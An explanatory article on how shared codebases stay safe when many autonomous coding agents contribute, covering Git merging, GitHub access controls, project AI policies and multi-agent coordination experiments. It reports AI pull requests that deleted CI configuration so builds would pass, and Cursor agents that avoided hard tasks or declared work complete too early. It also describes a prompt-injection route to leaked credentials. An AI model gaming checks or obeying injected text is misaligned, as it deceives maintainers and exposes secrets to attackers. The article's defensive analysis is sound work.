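# Keeping a shared codebase safe when many autonomous coding agents contribute at once

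## How code is shared, and what has to be kept safe

A codebase is the source code used to build a piece of software. Most large codebases have more than one author, so programmers manage them with version control software, which records every past state of the code, lets many people edit their own copies at once, and combines their changes. Most use Git, which Linus Torvalds wrote in 2005 for the developers of the Linux kernel. Websites such as GitHub host Git projects and let strangers propose changes to them.

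Many changes to shared codebases now come from coding agents. A coding agent is an AI model in a program that lets it read files, edit code, run commands and submit changes without a person directing each step. Many agents can work on one codebase at the same time, sometimes under a common plan and sometimes for people who do not know of each other. The customs for sharing code developed among human contributors, and it is uncertain how well they work for agents. The software has to keep working and stay secure. It also has to keep doing what its owners intended, which is a separate requirement and in some ways the hardest to check.

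### One change, from edit to main branch

Git's tutorial chapter *Basic Branching and Merging* walks through a repair like fixing a broken email address on a small website's contact page.

The website's files are in a repository, which holds the current version of the project and its history as a series of commits. A commit is a snapshot of the entire project at one moment, which Git stores with the author, the date and a link to the previous commit. A branch is a line of development made up of commits. Its name points to the newest commit and moves forward whenever someone adds another. By convention, the main branch (the tutorial uses the older name "master") holds the version that everybody treats as current. The live website runs from this branch.

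To repair the address, the programmer creates a branch named "hotfix" from the latest commit on the main branch, edits the page, and commits the result with the message "Fix broken email address". Visitors still see the broken address because the main branch has not changed. The test suite runs next. It is a collection of small programs that each run part of the software and compare the result with the expected one. One test might load the contact page and look for the right address. The suite checks only the behaviour that somebody thought to write a test for.

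In a one-person project, the programmer would now merge the hotfix branch, which means bringing its contents into the main branch. In a shared project, the programmer first opens a pull request, a proposal to merge one branch into another, so that other people can review the change. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes a page with the altered lines, the comments on them and the results of automated checks, and a box listing what the change still needs before anyone can merge it, such as an approving review. Someone without permission to write to the repository can open a pull request from a fork, a personal copy of the repository. Many projects also use continuous integration (CI), a service that automatically builds the software and runs the test suite on every proposed change.

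A project's maintainers are the people with the right to accept or refuse changes. Suppose one of them approves the repair. If nobody has changed the main branch in the meantime, Git has nothing to combine, so it moves the main branch forward to the new commit. Programmers call this a fast-forward.

### How a three-way merge works

Fast-forwards become rare once several contributors are working at the same time. In the tutorial, the same programmer had already begun a new page footer on another branch when the call about the email address came in. By the time the footer is ready, the repaired address is only on the main branch and the footer is only on its own branch, so copying either version over the other would erase one of the changes.

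Comparing just the two versions does not help much either, because a line that appears in only one of them could have been added by one contributor or deleted by the other. A three-way merge resolves this by also using the versions' common ancestor. Git first searches the history for the merge base, normally the last commit that both branches share, and then compares the tip of each branch with it, area by area. If only one branch changed an area, Git takes that branch's version. If both made the same change, Git takes that change. If they made different changes, the merge stops and somebody has to choose.

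| Common ancestor | Branch A | Branch B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| hello world | hola world | hello world | hola world |
| hello world | hola world | hola world | hola world |
| hello world | hola world | hello mundo | conflict |

The conflict in the table comes from Git's *Advanced Merging*, where a person resolves it as "hola mundo", a line that existed on neither branch. Git's designers deliberately made the tool handle only the unambiguous cases and leave the rest to someone who knows what the code is for.

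The procedure uses only three snapshots and ignores everything that happened between them, so a merge can restore a change that someone deliberately undid. Git's manual describes this case. Suppose both branches adopt the same change, and someone later undoes it on one of them. That branch now matches the ancestor, so the merge treats it as untouched and brings the change back. Git gives no warning because, under its rules, there is no conflict.

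### Textual, build and semantic conflicts

A textual conflict occurs when the version-control tool cannot combine two changes by itself, usually because both alter the same lines. The "Hola" and "mundo" changes are one example. *Automatic Detection and Resolution of Software Merge Conflicts* (2021) gives a smaller one, in which a loop runs while a counter is below 10, and one branch lowers the limit to 5 while the other raises it to 20. When Git finds a textual conflict, it marks the spot in the file, leaves both versions there and stops, so the conflict takes time to resolve but nobody can overlook it.

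A build conflict occurs when Git combines two changes without reporting a problem, but a compiler or another checking program then rejects the combined code. Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, describe one contributor changing a function to require an additional input while another adds a call to the function in its old form. Git combines the edits because they are in different places, and the result fails to build even though each branch builds on its own.

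In a semantic conflict the combined code builds, runs, and then does the wrong thing. Da Silva, Borba and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Semantic Conflicts with Unit Tests*, adapt an example from jsoup, an open-source Java project. A function that cleans up text happens to collapse double spaces twice, once directly and once inside another function that it calls. Two programmers notice the redundancy and each removes one call:

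```
cleanText():
    removeDuplicatedWords()
    removeComments()
    normalizeWhitespace()      (programmer A deletes this call)

removeDuplicatedWords():
    ...
    normalizeWhitespace()      (programmer B deletes this call)
```

Both programmers are right, and a few untouched lines separate their deletions, so the merge succeeds without a conflict. The merged code has neither call, so double spaces stay in the text. A test that inputs "the the", two spaces and "dog", and checks for double spaces, passes on the ancestor, A's branch and B's branch, and fails only on the merged code. Testing each branch by itself therefore cannot find this fault, however good the tests are.

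Da Silva and colleagues take their formal definition of a semantic conflict from a 1989 paper by Horwitz and co-workers. Each contribution has a specification it should satisfy, and two contributions conflict semantically when the merged program fails to satisfy both specifications together. Few developers write such specifications down. A program can sometimes detect that two changes interfere with each other, but no automatic check can determine in general whether the interference is unwanted, because that depends on what the developers intended.

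Whether a mistake causes a build conflict or a semantic conflict also depends on the programming language. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, give the example of a lookup function that returns a list while its new caller expects a dictionary, a structure that stores values under keys. A Java compiler would normally reject this mismatch. Python does not check for it before the program runs, so the mistake may surface only when a user triggers the call.

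### What a coding agent is, and how it differs from a human contributor

An agent is a model plus a harness. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) starts from this definition and studies the source code of eleven such systems. The model alone only turns text into more text. The harness gives it the task and some of the code, and the model outputs a request, such as to open a file or run the tests. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the model finishes or reaches a limit. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) sets four conditions for calling something a harness: this loop, tools through which the model acts on its surroundings, management of what the model reads, and controls such as limits and verification. The smallest harness examined in *Harness Engineering* has about a hundred lines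 of code, and the large commercial ones are thousands of times longer.

The harness affects safety because it determines which commands the agent may run and which need a person's approval. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) points out that a harness update can also change how an agent behaves while the model stays the same. A maintainer therefore needs to know more than which model wrote a change to understand how the agent behaved.

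The most obvious difference between agents and human contributors is speed. An agent can finish a small repair in minutes and start the next one at once. Xu and colleagues note that older research on merge conflicts assumed developers who work in shifts and type at a human pace. With faster contributors, more changes are open at any moment, and the version of the main branch that each one started from goes out of date sooner. A company can also add agents quickly, which makes this worse. Hiring ten programmers takes months, whereas Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, about its hosted agent service, describes running many agents as starting many harnesses that hold no state of their own.

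Someone who has worked on a project for a year may remember why an odd-looking function is there, but each session of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, begins with a fresh context window, the stretch of text that a model can take into account at once. Claude Code can carry knowledge between sessions through instruction files that people write and notes that the agent itself keeps. The model reads both as context at the start of a session, but nothing forces it to follow them, so a team that wants to rule out an action has to block it in the harness.

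Copies of one model may also share blind spots, so a copy reviewing code may well overlook the same kinds of error as the copy that wrote it. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the general concern to Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed in 2021 that decision-makers who share one scoring rule fail together, and that noisier but independent judges can produce a better result overall. Mixing vendors may help less than hoped, since *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tended to miss the same forecasting questions in the same direction. Forecasting is very different from code review, though, so this is only weak evidence that agents from different companies would overlook the same problems in a pull request.

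### Working behaviour, security and intent

Working behaviour is the most familiar thing to protect. After a change, the software should still do what it did before, plus whatever the change was for. Most of the evidence for this comes from the test suite.

Security needs separate attention because tests mostly confirm that expected uses work, while a security hole lets an attacker do something nobody expected. A contact form may store every message correctly and also let any visitor read everyone else's messages. Agents add another risk because they read comments, bug reports and files that outsiders wrote. An attacker can place text there that the agent mistakes for an instruction, which is known as prompt injection. In an early design of its hosted service, Anthropic ran the code that the agent wrote in the same container as access credentials. An injected instruction only had to get the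 model to read its own environment to expose the credentials, and an attacker who obtained them could start new sessions without restrictions. Anthropic then moved the credentials to where that code could not reach them.

Intent is what the owners require of the code, whether or not a test checks it. Such requirements, called intent constraints, may include banning a dependency (an outside library on which the code relies) because of its licence, requiring all database access to go through one module, or keeping to a decision made years ago not to offer some feature. For example, an agent asked to count visitors to a website might add a reputable analytics library, even though the owners have promised never to track anyone. The tests would pass and a security scan would find nothing, but the owners would have refused the change. Intent constraints are often found only in old discussions or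 people's memories, so an agent that begins each session afresh has little chance of discovering them. New human programmers have the same trouble for a while, but they can ask colleagues and remember the answers.

### Who hands out the work

The risk to all of these depends partly on how the agents get their tasks. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it works for. A principal with several agents can put them under a central planner (some papers say "orchestrator"), which may be a person, a program or another agent. The planner sees the whole goal, divides it into tasks and assigns them. Mediratta and colleagues, who built a benchmark called ParallACT to study agents without such a planner, illustrate the difference a planner makes with a line of code that sorts a list. One request is for sorting that ignores capitalisation, and another is for an option to sort in descending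 order. A planner that sees both requests can arrange for a single sorting call that does both.

A principal may instead start several agents on one goal and let them organise themselves, for example by taking tasks from a shared list or dividing the work through messages. Their work can still conflict, but they know that they have teammates, and the principal's wishes can settle any dispute.

When many principals use separate agents, even that common ground is missing. Each agent has one request and may have no information about the other agents. In the sorting example, both agents follow their instructions correctly but rewrite the same call in incompatible ways, so someone has to write a third version that serves both. Using one planner for everyone is hard in a large project. Mediratta and colleagues argue that it would have to gather requests from thousands of principals, and would become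 a bottleneck, a source of delay and a single point of failure. Authority is also a problem, because a planner that works for one principal has no standing to decide for another when the two want incompatible things.

Real projects can combine these arrangements. A company might use a planner to coordinate twenty agents and submit their combined work as one pull request to a project with hundreds of other contributors. The planner coordinates work within the company, but the company is still a separate principal from the project's other contributors.

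Open-source projects, whose code anyone may read, copy and propose to change, mostly resemble the case of many principals. Contributors tend to choose their own tasks for their own reasons, and many never learn of each other. These projects have no central planner, but they do control which changes are merged. Anyone may be able to open a pull request, but only people with write access to the repository can merge it, according to GitHub's *Incorporating changes from a pull request*. A project can also require every change to pass certain checks or go through a merge queue, a service that tests changes in order, each against the code it will be merged into. A maintainer who reviewed the two deletions in the text-cleaning example one at a time would still have found each of them correct, and maintainers do not gain reading time as the number of agents grows.

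## Who may propose a change and who may merge it

An open-source project can let thousands of strangers propose changes while trusting only a few people to merge them into the version everybody runs. This worked for years, largely because strangers could submit only as much code as they were willing to write.

### Rights, protected branches and code owners

GitHub gives people different levels of access to a repository. Someone with read access can view and copy the code, comment on it and open pull requests from a fork. Everyone has read access to a public repository. Write access also lets someone push commits to the project's own branches and merge pull requests. An administrator can also change the settings, including the rules that restrict everybody else.

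By default, anyone with write access to a GitHub repository can change any file on the main branch without approval. An administrator can prevent this by protecting the branch, so that it accepts only changes that meet chosen conditions. Typically a change has to arrive through a pull request, pass CI and get approval from one or two people with write access. Authors cannot approve their own pull requests. An administrator can also have GitHub discard approvals whenever new commits arrive, since an author could otherwise get a harmless change approved and then add something else.

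The required approvals may still come from people who know nothing about the part of the code in question. A code-owner file deals with this by matching folders to the people responsible for them:

```
*             @site-team
/payments/    @payments-team
/.github/     @admins
```

GitHub assigns reviewers using the last line in the CODEOWNERS file that matches a changed file. If one line gives the whole repository to the site team and a later line gives the payments folder to the payments team, GitHub asks the payments team to review changes to that folder. If the branch rules also require code-owner review, nobody can merge those changes until someone on the payments team approves them.

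Of these rules, code ownership does the most to protect the intent behind the code. A payments engineer may remember a promise to a bank never to store card numbers, even if no test checks for it. But GitHub can verify only that an account with the right permission submitted an approval, not that anybody read the change or that different people control the author's and approver's accounts.

### How the Linux kernel delegates merging

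The Linux kernel has too many contributors for one group of reviewers, so its developers divide the work by subject. According to the kernel documentation's *How the development process works*, only Linus Torvalds can merge changes into the mainline, the kernel's main branch. But he personally chose only 112 of the more than 9,500 patches (changes sent as text, by email in the kernel's case) in one older release. The rest came through maintainers who each look after one subsystem, such as networking or memory management.

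Suppose a programmer fixes a driver for a wireless card and emails the patch to the relevant mailing list. Other developers comment, and the wireless maintainer accepts the patch into a separate copy of the kernel source. The networking maintainer then pulls it from there. Every two or three months Torvalds opens a merge window of about two weeks, during which the networking maintainer asks him to pull the accumulated work. Torvalds examines some of it closely, but he usually relies on the subsystem maintainers, who in turn rely on the maintainers who send them work. Kernel developers call this the chain of trust, and it rarely has more than two or three links.

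The chain sends each patch to somebody who knows that part of the kernel, so Torvalds does not have to understand every driver. It also makes each part of the kernel dependent on very few people, most of whom also have day jobs. Tom's Hardware reported in *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* that one reviewer had given up the role because AI-generated patches wasted so much time.

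### From contributor to committer at Apache

The Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit organisation that houses hundreds of open-source projects, has a more formal route to write access. A newcomer starts as a contributor, sending patches, improving documentation or answering questions on the mailing list. When a member of the project's management committee thinks a contributor has earned trust, the committee discusses the person in private and votes. If the vote succeeds and the contributor accepts, they sign a licence agreement and become a committer, with write access. Committers who help run the project may later join the committee, whose members cast the binding votes on releases.

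Before inviting a contributor, the committee wants to see how they work over time, including how they take criticism and whether they come back to fix what they broke. Even a good patch cannot show this on its own, and the foundation does not set a number of patches that earns an invitation.

The kernel and Apache both assume that a good record predicts good conduct. It usually does, but in the case of the xz backdoor, a patient contributor gained a maintainer's rights and then abused them. Both projects also depend on the unwritten assumption that making a proposal takes effort. A contributor had to find the fault, understand the surrounding code, write a repair and explain it. Most people who did not care much about the project gave up before a maintainer had spent any time on them.

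The effort of writing a pull request never kept out every unwanted contribution. The kernel's documentation has long discouraged beginners from sending spelling corrections, because they distract reviewers. An older GitHub setting, described in *Introducing temporary interaction limits*, could restrict who commented or opened pull requests for 24 hours when a discussion became heated. In 2021 GitHub let maintainers restrict code reviews as well, after spammy approvals had become a nuisance. These measures dealt with occasional bad behaviour by people, and they suited a time when a pull request took an afternoon to write.

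### What happened when proposals became cheap

A coding agent can now find an open issue (a bug report or request on the project's page), write a patch and describe it without its principal reading any of the code. Some of these patches are useful. Miguel de Icaza maintains SwiftTerm, a library for building terminal programs, and estimates that AI played some part in about 80% of the pull requests he receives. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), he writes that the early AI contributions patched over symptoms, but those of the past year are mostly close to the right answer. He is grateful that people who would once have sent only a complaint now also send a possible fix.

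Maintainers use the term "AI slop" for low-value material generated quickly and in bulk. In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) measured how often maintainers apply the term to pull requests. They searched 10,000 popular, mature GitHub repositories for pull requests whose title or label contained "slop" or a similar phrase such as "ai spam". They included titles because maintainers often rename the pull requests they reject. The search, which ran to the end of July 2026, found 1,959 matches. One of the researchers checked them by hand and removed 173 unrelated ones, leaving 1,786 pull requests by 1,074 authors.

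Maintainers flagged 13 of the pull requests opened in September 2025, 50 of those opened in October, 62 of those opened in January 2026, and 342 of those opened in May. The number stayed near that level in June and July. Only 76 of the 10,000 repositories had any flagged pull requests, and about 42% of the total came from two of them: transformers, Hugging Face's library of AI models, and click, a Python library for command-line programs. The true number is certainly higher, because the search misses bad pull requests that maintainers closed without using one of the search terms. The researchers acknowledge that part of the rise may come from the word "slop" becoming fashionable.

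Maintainers merged 11 of the 1,786 pull requests, or 0.6%. Raskin and colleagues contrast this with the 84.73% merge rate that an earlier study found across 166,884 pull requests from before AI coding tools. The contrast is less dramatic than it looks, because the new sample contains only work that maintainers had already condemned, while the earlier sample was not restricted in this way. In both samples the median pull request had one commit and changed two files, so maintainers cannot identify slop just by looking for very large changes.

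Authors disclosed AI use from the start in only 13.9% of the flagged pull requests, and in another 1.6% after a maintainer asked. Some of the rest may have come from inexperienced people whose code only looked machine-made. But only 4.1% of authors protested in any way, whether by denying that they had used AI or by asking the maintainer to reopen the pull request.

The researchers also recorded why maintainers flagged or closed each one:

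| Maintainer's reason | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| None given | 439 |
| Broke the project's AI policy | 141 |
| Changes made no sense | 122 |
| Looked AI-generated | 117 |
| Changes had no value | 92 |
| Broke other contribution rules | 88 |
| Author's profile | 82 |
| Duplicated an open pull request | 76 |
| Too little sign of testing | 67 |
| Did not fix the problem | 64 |
| Failed to build | 42 |
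| Might be malicious | 3 |

These are the most frequent reasons, along with suspected malice, and one pull request can appear under several. Raskin and colleagues write that most had no explanation, but by their own count only 439, about a quarter, had none, and 339 of those came from transformers and click. Failed builds are a small part of the list. An automatic check can find those and look for duplicates or missing tests, but only somebody who knows the project can decide that a change is pointless. Half of the rejected pull requests were closed within about six hours, so maintainers evidently decided quickly. Even quick decisions interrupt other work, and a maintainer who closes pull requests on a hunch will sometimes be wrong.

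### GitHub's new limits

GitHub spent much of 2026 giving maintainers ways to receive fewer pull requests. In February it announced two settings in *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026). One turns pull requests off entirely and hides existing ones, which suits a repository that only mirrors code kept elsewhere. The other lets only collaborators, meaning people with write access, open new pull requests, though everyone can still read and comment.

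Both settings exclude every stranger. In June GitHub (2026) added a milder option, which caps how many pull requests a person without write access may have open in a repository at one time. Anyone who reaches the cap has to close a pull request or get one merged before opening another. Drafts do not count towards the cap, and maintainers can put trusted contributors on a bypass list. Since August, according to GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026), an organisation has been able to set the cap for all its repositories at once.

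*Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026) describes two further additions. At the end of June, GitHub let projects restrict new issues to collaborators. Chiang considers this the more serious step because people who do not write code report problems mainly through issues. In October, GitHub let projects automatically exempt from the pull-request cap any account above a certain age or with a certain number of merged pull requests in that repository.

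The cap works against one account that floods a project. It would have slowed down the most prolific author in the slop study, who opened 52 of the flagged pull requests. But the median author opened only one. Even a cap of one, the strictest possible, would have let most of those authors through, because the trouble came from hundreds of people each sending a single bad change.

The exemptions depend on the older assumption about records, which agents have also weakened. An account ages without any effort, and somebody who points an agent at small, safe repairs can collect merged pull requests much faster than somebody writing them by hand. The team behind GRASS, an open-source mapping program, adopted the cap but left the bypass list empty. Choinière (2026), in *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*, explained to colleagues that the cap would then still protect the project if somebody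 hijacked a close collaborator's account.

### What projects now ask of contributors

Many projects have also written rules about AI. In *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026) found AI policies for contributors in 245 of the 2,000 most popular active repositories on GitHub. They added the policies of 36 well-known projects and organisations, for a total of 281. These policies are new. Of 92 dedicated policy files they tracked in a wider search, 84 dated from 2026, and maintainers had already revised about half.

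The rules differ in what they require a maintainer to find out:

| Rule | Examples | What maintainers have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| No AI-generated contributions | Zig, yt-dlp | Whether a model produced any of it |
| Disclosure | Deno, Kafka | Whether the contributor was honest about using AI |
| A person answers for the change | Mastodon, Linux | Whether that person understands it |
| Vouching | Ghostty | Whether somebody they trust knows the sender |
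| No outside code | Flue, tldraw | Nothing about the sender |

Bans on AI contributions are fairly rare, though they get the most attention. Of the 281 policies, 14.9% forbid AI in code contributions and 83.3% permit or encourage it. Chiang cites a separate tracking site that counted 24 bans among 221 large projects in November 2026. The Zig programming language project rejects AI-generated prose as well as code, and the video downloader yt-dlp excludes AI tools from every kind of contribution. Maintainers can't reliably detect a careful contributor who breaks such a rule, but a ban lets them reject an obvious violation by citing the rule instead of arguing about the code.

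Nearly half of the policies require disclosure, but their rules for how to disclose vary. The data-streaming project Kafka asks contributors to name the AI tool in a line at the end of the commit message, such as "Co-Authored-By", while the Python library Requests tells them to remove such lines. An agent that adds one by default therefore follows Kafka's policy but violates that of Requests. Many policies are also vague about how much AI use requires disclosure. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) describes projects that ask for it only when the AI's contribution was "significant" or "meaningful".

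For most of 2026, the Linux kernel project used a formal label to disclose AI help with patches, but it later dropped the label. Its first rules on AI came out with Linux 7.0. *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (It's FOSS, 2026) reports that, after a discussion among maintainers in late 2025, the project asked contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line to patches written with AI help. In July Christian Brauner (2026) proposed leaving out the model's name, which he considered free advertising. At least one maintainer was already deleting the lines before applying patches. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior kernel developers, argued for keeping the label because he reviewed a patch differently if a model had helped to write it.

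By October he had changed his mind. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10% of the 18,533 commits in the forthcoming version carried the label disclosing AI use, while developers believed that actual use was much higher. Some contributors had never heard of the requirement and others ignored it, so reviewers could infer almost nothing from a missing label. Torvalds objected to any rule against particular tools and said that developers need to understand their code, whatever tools they use. The September version of the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* asked for the label, but the copy from early November does not. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a blog post highly critical of the change, quotes a report that maintainers still want contributors to explain in the covering email how they made a patch.

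The kernel's policy still makes a person responsible for each patch. Every patch needs a "Signed-off-by" line, in which the sender certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that they have the right to submit the code. An AI agent may not add this line, and the person who adds it must review all the generated code and take full responsibility for it. Such rules are common. Hora and colleagues found that 43.4% of the policies they studied explicitly hold the human contributor accountable, and none stated that accountability was unnecessary.

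A contributor who is formally accountable for code may still not understand it. De Icaza describes contributors who paste a maintainer's comments into a chatbot and paste back its output. They have signed for the code and answer every question, but the answers come from a model, and passing them through a person slows the exchange.

The project behind Ghostty, a terminal program, screens contributors with a system called Vouch, in which an existing participant has to vouch for a newcomer before the newcomer can contribute. People who send clearly bad AI work go on a public list that blocks their future contributions, and other projects may use the list too. Sharing the list usefully warns other projects, but one maintainer's mistake can also get somebody wrongly blocked from several of them.

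Some projects have stopped taking outside code. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) describes how Flue, a framework for building agents, automatically closes every external pull request and turns it into an issue or a discussion. The drawing tool tldraw also refuses outside pull requests. The reasoning is that if an agent will write the code anyway, the outsider's valuable contribution is the description of the problem, which the maintainers would rather give to an agent they have set up themselves.

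The software company Vercel does something similar with its AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications, which by late June 2026 had over 1,000 open issues and almost 800 pull requests. Vercel set up separate agents to reproduce bugs, fix them and review the fixes, while a person did the merging. Four weeks later, these agents were writing 25 to 35% of the project's merged pull requests. Lars Grammel, an engineer there, said the team comes to trust a particular agent configuration after it has repeatedly fixed a certain kind of bug.

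This applies the Apache idea of a record to software. One practical advantage is that the team knows exactly which model, instructions and tools produced the record, which it does not know about an outsider's. The outsider may have recently switched models, and even a harness update can change how the same model behaves. For the same reason, Vercel's trust should lapse, at least partly, whenever the team changes the configuration.

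### Whether to filter by sender

Filtering by sender is attractive because it is quick. A program can check an account's age or past work in a moment, whereas a reviewer may need an hour to find out that a plausible patch solves a problem nobody has. In the transformers repository, a bot flags pull requests from new accounts and from accounts that have copied an unusual number of repositories within 24 hours. Review time is scarce, as the backlog at the Apache project DataFusion shows, and giving it to people who have been reliable before is a sensible bet.

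A project that stops reading strangers' patches will eventually run short of committers, because every reliable contributor was once unknown. Apache's committers, for example, began by sending patches as strangers. There is already some sign of harm. Raskin and colleagues cite an analysis of 294 repositories in which merge rates fell as pull requests increased in 2025, and fell further for one-time contributors than for others. The analysis doesn't show whether good newcomers suffered, since many one-time contributors may have been sending worse code.

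Rules about which tools contributors may use also exclude experienced people. De Icaza offered the game engine Godot a small bug fix that his team had already used in production. He disclosed that he had used AI, and the project rejected the fix under its guidelines. His team has 60 to 80 such improvements in its private copy, and they may well stay there. The fix would have had a better chance if he hadn't mentioned the AI, so the guidelines give contributors a reason to hide their use of it.

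A project can accept changes from strangers without its maintainers reading every submission. At curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, no person looks at a pull request until it has passed about 200 automatic CI jobs, which are the same for strangers and veterans. Its maintainer reports that pull requests have not been a problem, although fake security reports were, and curl stopped paying rewards for security reports because of them. Few projects have a test suite like curl's, however, and passing the tests does not show that the maintainers want the change. Asking newcomers to discuss an idea before sending code seems a better first barrier than refusing them, since it takes a sincere contributor a few minutes and lets the maintainers decline before anybody writes code.

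### What an agent's account should be allowed to do

To be useful, an agent only needs permission to read the code, run the tests in an isolated workspace and push commits to a fork or its own branch. The kernel's rules allow no more than that. An assistant may find a bug, write and test a repair and prepare the message, but it "must never send anything itself", so a person decides whether to send it to the maintainers. Some other projects let agents open pull requests. The Plate text editor project welcomes them, while the testing tool Vitest labels fully automated ones and closes them after three days unless a real person responds. Letting agents open pull requests seems reasonable where maintainers have agreed to it and can identify the principal.

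GitHub prevents authors from approving their own pull requests, but it checks only whether the accounts differ. If one principal runs two agents with write access under separate accounts, one agent can approve the other's change and satisfy the branch rules without a second person being involved. Projects should therefore not count an agent's approval towards the required number. An agent's review can still be useful as advice. De Icaza, for example, runs two AI reviewers on each contribution before he reads it line by line.

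Agents should also be unable to change the rules used to check their work. Raskin and colleagues found one flagged pull request that edited the project's automated workflow and another that deleted the CI configuration so that the build would pass. A code-owner entry for those files, like the last line of the example above, sends any change to them to an administrator. The code-owner file needs the same protection, and no agent should have administrator rights.

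The fairest rule is that the principal who submits an agent's work is responsible for it, and the maintainer who merges it is responsible for that decision. When a project runs its own agents, the same team may hold both roles, which is a good reason to have someone else review the work. The rule's weakness is that a person can accept responsibility for twenty agents' patches almost as quickly as for one. A cap on open pull requests per principal would limit this, but GitHub applies its cap per account, so someone with ten agent accounts can open ten times as many.

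## Dividing the work with and without a central planner

Open-source maintainers can only sort changes after they arrive, but a principal who runs all the agents can divide the work before any of them writes code. The principal can appoint a central planner or let the agents choose their own tasks. Companies tried both in 2026, with up to a thousand agents on one codebase, and their results seem to conflict. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, stopped running agents without a planner because they blocked each other and avoided the hard work, while Anthropic and Microsoft built large programs without a planning agent.

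### Equal agents and a shared lock file

Cursor tested whether many agents could complete a project that takes a human team months, mainly by having them write a web browser from scratch. Lin described the first attempts in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026). All the agents had the same role, and a shared file listed what each was doing. An agent was supposed to read the file, claim a free task in it and start work.

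Two agents could read the file at the same moment and claim the same task, so Cursor added a lock. An agent had to take the lock before changing the file and release it afterwards, while any others that wanted to change the file waited. Twenty agents worked about as fast as two or three. Some agents held the lock too long or never released it, and some failed while holding it. Others changed the file without taking the lock. Lin adds in *Towards self-driving codebases*, a longer account from February, that more detailed prompts did not help.

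Cursor then tried optimistic concurrency control, which lets any agent read the file at any time but accepts a change only if no other agent has altered the file since that read. If two agents try to claim the same task, the first claim succeeds and the second fails, so the second agent has to reread the file and choose another task. Agents don't have to wait for a lock, and an agent that crashes can't leave the file locked.

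This was faster and more robust, but the agents still chose their tasks badly. They made small, safe changes and avoided the difficult parts of the browser, so the project went for long periods without real progress. Lin attributes this to no agent being responsible for the browser as a whole. The agents were also avoiding conflicts with each other, which are more likely on hard tasks because those usually require changing many files over a long time. Lin doesn't count the tasks that agents took or avoided, so this part of the account relies on Cursor's own reading of its logs.

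### Planners that write no code

Cursor's next design separated the roles. A planner wrote a complete plan, an executor handed out the tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge decided whether another round was needed. This solved many of the coordination problems, but every round took as long as its slowest worker. The plan also stayed fixed until the next round, even when workers found that part of it was wrong.

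To make the system more flexible, Cursor combined the planner and the executor in one agent that ran continuously. That agent had to explore the code, plan, start workers, check on them, review and merge their changes, and decide when the project was finished. It began to pause at random, do the workers' tasks itself, and declare the project complete too early. Lin concluded that it had too many jobs at once.

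The design that Cursor kept has a root planner, which is responsible for the whole goal and writes no code. When part of the goal is large enough to need its own plan, the root planner starts a subplanner for that part, and the subplanner can start further subplanners. In a browser project, one subplanner might handle page layout and pass the layout of tables to another. Workers take single tasks and complete them in their own copies of the repository, without talking to each other. When a worker finishes, it sends a report to the planner that requested the task, including any problems it found and anything it did differently. These reports let planners revise their plans without following every edit.

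For a while, Cursor also used an integrator, an agent that checked and merged everybody's work. With hundreds of workers it became a bottleneck, as the lock file had, so Cursor removed it and left workers to merge their own changes and resolve conflicts themselves. Cursor also accepted a small, steady rate of errors in exchange for speed.

The browser run lasted about a week, with several hundred agents working at the same time, running OpenAI models such as GPT-5.2. They wrote over a million lines of code and made up to about 1,000 commits an hour. Lin calls the result almost entirely runnable but reports no test score, conflict count or security review for it. The models also changed while Cursor was changing the design, and Cursor did not compare the designs on the same task under equal conditions. Its account helps explain how each design failed, but it doesn't measure how much the planners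 helped.

The planners could not supply requirements that people had left out. Cursor's instructions asked for a browser from scratch, yet the agents brought in outside libraries for parts they could have written themselves. They stopped doing this in a later run, after Cursor listed the libraries they could not use. An early version of the browser also had a structure that could not grow into a full browser, which Lin blames on the original specification.

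### Sixteen agents and one kernel bug

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published in February 2026 by Anthropic researcher Carlini, describes a large project with no planning agent. Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. The goal was a compiler that could build the Linux kernel.

Each agent worked in its own container, on its own copy of the repository. To claim a task, it added a small text file named after the task to a folder called "current_tasks" and pushed the file to the shared repository. Git refuses a push from a copy that lacks the latest commits, so if two agents claimed the same task, the slower one had to update its copy before pushing. It then found the other's claim and had to pick a different task. When an agent finished, it merged the other agents' latest changes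 into its work, pushed the result and deleted its claim. The harness then started a new session. The agents had no other way to communicate.

This is also a locking system, but it did not stall as Cursor's did. One likely reason is that Carlini's agents used a separate file for each task, so a forgotten claim blocked only that task, whereas all of Cursor's agents needed the same file. Carlini also used fewer agents than Cursor, and a newer model than the Claude model Cursor had tried.

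For most of the project, the agents divided the work by test. A compiler's test suite contains many independent programs, so each agent could choose a different failing one. Once 99% of the tests passed, each agent tried to get a different open-source project, such as SQLite or Redis, to compile.

The work of building the Linux kernel did not divide up in this way. All 16 agents hit the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Adding agents did not help, because every agent's build failed on that bug.

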